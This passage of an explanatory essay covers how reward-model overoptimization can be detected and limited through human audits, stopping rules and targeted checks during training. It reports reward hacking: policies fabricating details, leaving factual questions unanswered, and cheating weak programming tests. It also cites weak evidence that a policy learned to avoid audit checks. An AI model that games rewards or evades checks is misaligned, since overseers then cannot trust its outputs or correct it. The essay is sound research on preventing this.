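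The same paper reports that real reward models look safer than this. The researchers scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with two reward models, and one of the two also scored 16,000 texts written by a language model. The scores were roughly normal in most tests, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence in 1% of responses would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03. Thin-tailed scores suggest thin-tailed errors but do not prove them. The paper's reassuring theorem for thin tails also assumes that errors are independent of quality, which the researchers think is false in practice. Both reward models are several years old.

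An exploit does not need an extreme score if it is rare enough for the audit to miss it. Consider three possible outputs, with the same scores and qualities as in the earlier example of a bad output that narrowly outscored a good one. This time the bad output makes up 1 in 1,000 of the base policy's outputs instead of 2%:

| Output | Share of base policy's outputs | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
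| Good | 49.95% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49.95% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exploit | 0.1% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

An audit of 200 random outputs has an 82% chance of containing no exploit. The measured correlation is then 1.00, which would suggest that no limit is needed, but the actual correlation is 0.99. Best-of-n raises average quality from 0.75 to a peak of 0.895 at n = 9, and the average is still 0.87 at n = 64. Beyond about n = 357, best-of-n does worse than random selection. Finding no exploit in 200 random outputs shows only that exploits are uncommon. Their share could still be as high as 1.5%, and at that rate 17% of best-of-12 selections would have an exploit among their candidates.

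Two reward models with the same measured accuracy can also fail in opposite ways. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies against two small reward models that each ranked 79.8% of held-out pairs correctly. When asked about studies, laws and companies that do not exist, policies trained against the first reward model invented details 97% to 100% of the time. Policies trained against the second left 67% or 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, depending on the starting model.

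Maier, Maier and David (2025) conclude in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and that developers of general-purpose AI therefore need a principled limit on optimization. Their larger worry is that strong optimization could lead to an irreversible loss of control. Their claim about the breaking point fits the evidence on audits, since the same correlation is compatible with very different breaking points. But a developer may still notice the breaking point during optimization if quality declines gradually and someone keeps checking.

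### Auditing again as optimization proceeds

A developer can start with a level of optimization that the guarantee allows, such as best-of-4, and collect new human ratings before each increase. These ratings should be of outputs from the optimized system, so that the developer can measure how well the reward model tracks human judgment on unfamiliar outputs instead of predicting it.

Comparing average ratings at two levels takes many ratings if the developer rates separate outputs for each. In the running example, going from best-of-4 to best-of-8 should add 0.30 points, and an 80% chance of detecting that requires nearly 700 ratings. The developer needs far fewer if they draw eight responses to a prompt and compare the best of the first four with the best of all eight. Half the time these are the same response, so there is nothing to rate. When they differ, the expected gap is 0.59 points,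 so about 80 such pairs, or 160 ratings, are enough. Later doublings add less quality and need more pairs.

Wahi notes that true reward may start to fall while the reward model's score is still rising, so it is unsafe to keep optimizing until the score levels off. A stopping rule needs evidence about quality that the optimization cannot influence, so the audit ratings must stay out of training. If the developer retrains the reward model on them, the next check needs a new set.

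The frequency of the checks matters too. *EvalStop* (2026) describes a system that stops training jobs when periodic evaluations reveal overoptimization. In a test on generated workloads, the system saved 24% of the planned computation when it evaluated jobs after every 5% of training, but less than 1% when it evaluated them after every 30%, because it detected overoptimization too late.

Some researchers track the correlation between score and true reward over a moving window of recent outputs. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did this while training a language model on yes-or-no legal questions. Their reward depended on citations, legal jargon and length, but not on whether the answer was right. The average reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the moving correlation stayed near zero. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because responses grew until they hit the length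 limit, which cut off the final answer.

A correlation near zero was a correct warning here, but this reward had little to do with correctness from the start. A reward model that starts well and gets worse is a harder case, because a falling correlation could simply reflect range restriction. The slope of ratings against scores and the average rating are safer to track in that case.

Even an average can mislead if it measures the wrong thing. Sahoo and Shenk scored a correct answer +1, a wrong answer −1 and a missing answer 0. By their figures, the model's average gold score on the test questions fell only from about 0.10 before training to 0.04 afterwards, even though the model had stopped answering. Human raters could make the same mistake if their instructions do not mention missing answers.

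### Choosing the peak of noisy ratings

After auditing several levels, a developer will want to choose the one with the highest average rating. That average is probably too high, because the level probably came first partly by luck. If five levels are equally good and each has 50 ratings, the highest observed average will exceed the true average by about 0.23 points. This error is about three-quarters the size of the 0.30-point gain expected from doubling n from 4 to 8.

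*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for this effect. If K candidates have measured gains with a standard deviation of σ, and a share h² of the variance in measured gains is real, the best-measured candidate overstates its true gain by

(1 − h²) × σ × e(K)

on average. The share h² plays the same role as the reliability of a rating. The problem is worse if the developer accepts only changes that look like improvements. Suppose a change truly lowers quality by one standard error of the measurement. It will look like an improvement 16% of the time, and on those occasions its measured effect will be 1.53 standard errors too high on average, so it will appear to raise quality by about half a standard error.

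This bias shows up consistently in practice. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared tuned systems' reported scores with reference values, using 11 open-weight models, and found that the winner's own score overstated its performance. Adding a confidence interval did not help, because the interval was centred on the same inflated number. The same risk applies when a developer uses a few gold labels to tune the strength of optimization, as in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), and then quotes the score from the tuning data.

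The remedy is to choose the optimization level with one set of ratings and estimate its quality with another. Smoothing also helps keep one lucky reading from counting as the peak, so Wang and colleagues measured the fall in true reward from the peak of a smoothed curve. In their first training run, the curve peaked at step 370 of 600, but the decline afterward was not statistically significant. A developer who finds a plateau like this should choose the weakest optimization on it, since optimizing more brings no measurable gain and moves further from the outputs the audit covered.

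### Audits during training

In some recent experiments, audits take place during training, and the policy loses reward when one finds a bad response. Wang and colleagues checked a random share of responses against the average of two larger reward models, which served as the gold standard. For each checked response, the gold score replaced the ordinary one, and the policy received a penalty if the ordinary score had been much higher than the gold score.

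They kept the share of checked responses times the size of the fine constant, so that the expected fine stayed the same. Frequent checks with mild fines worked better than rare checks with severe ones. Automated judges compared each final policy's responses with those of the policy before reinforcement learning:

| Share of responses checked | Size of fine | Win rate over the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
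| None | None | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to noise in training, because a few very large penalties dominate the updates. They also tried checking only responses on which two reward models disagreed by more than a threshold. This worked about as well per check as random selection, but the share of responses checked rose from 5% to 8.2% as the policy changed. Slightly more responses than expected fell just below the threshold, which is weak evidence that the policy was learning to avoid checks.

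Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, found that the choice of responses to audit can matter a great deal. Their models wrote programs that had to pass a weak test, and at the start the models cheated to pass it in about a quarter of responses. A stronger test could detect the cheating but took too many resources to run on every response. The training algorithm, GRPO, rewards each response relative to others for the same prompt, so a cheat that is the only one of 16 responses to pass is reinforced about four times as strongly as it would be if eight of the 16 passed. Li and colleagues ran the stronger test first on prompts where few responses had passed.

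On one set of programming problems, this drove cheating close to zero within about ten training steps. Checking prompts in random order with the same penalty left cheating at 36% to 52% late in training and used about twice as many checks. A pass earned 3.5, an honest failure 0.5, and a caught cheat −2.5. When a caught cheat instead earned 0.5, the same as an honest failure, checking prompts with few passes was no better than checking random ones.

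The two studies reached different conclusions about targeting, perhaps because they targeted different things. Li and colleagues looked for the cheating that training was about to reinforce most, while Wang and colleagues looked for disagreement between reward models. Cheating on a programming test is also more clear-cut than an answer that scores somewhat too high.

Neither design is ready for a small human audit. A training run in Wang and colleagues' experiment produced about 307,000 responses, so checking even 2% of them would take more than 6,000 ratings. Both studies also used consistent automated standards, and Li and colleagues assume their strong test is reliable. With raters like those in the running example, 16% of single ratings fall more than a point below the response's true score, so fines based on single ratings would often punish good responses and add the kind of noise that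 made rare, severe fines ineffective. A developer with a few hundred labels will get more from using them between stages of optimization to decide whether to continue.
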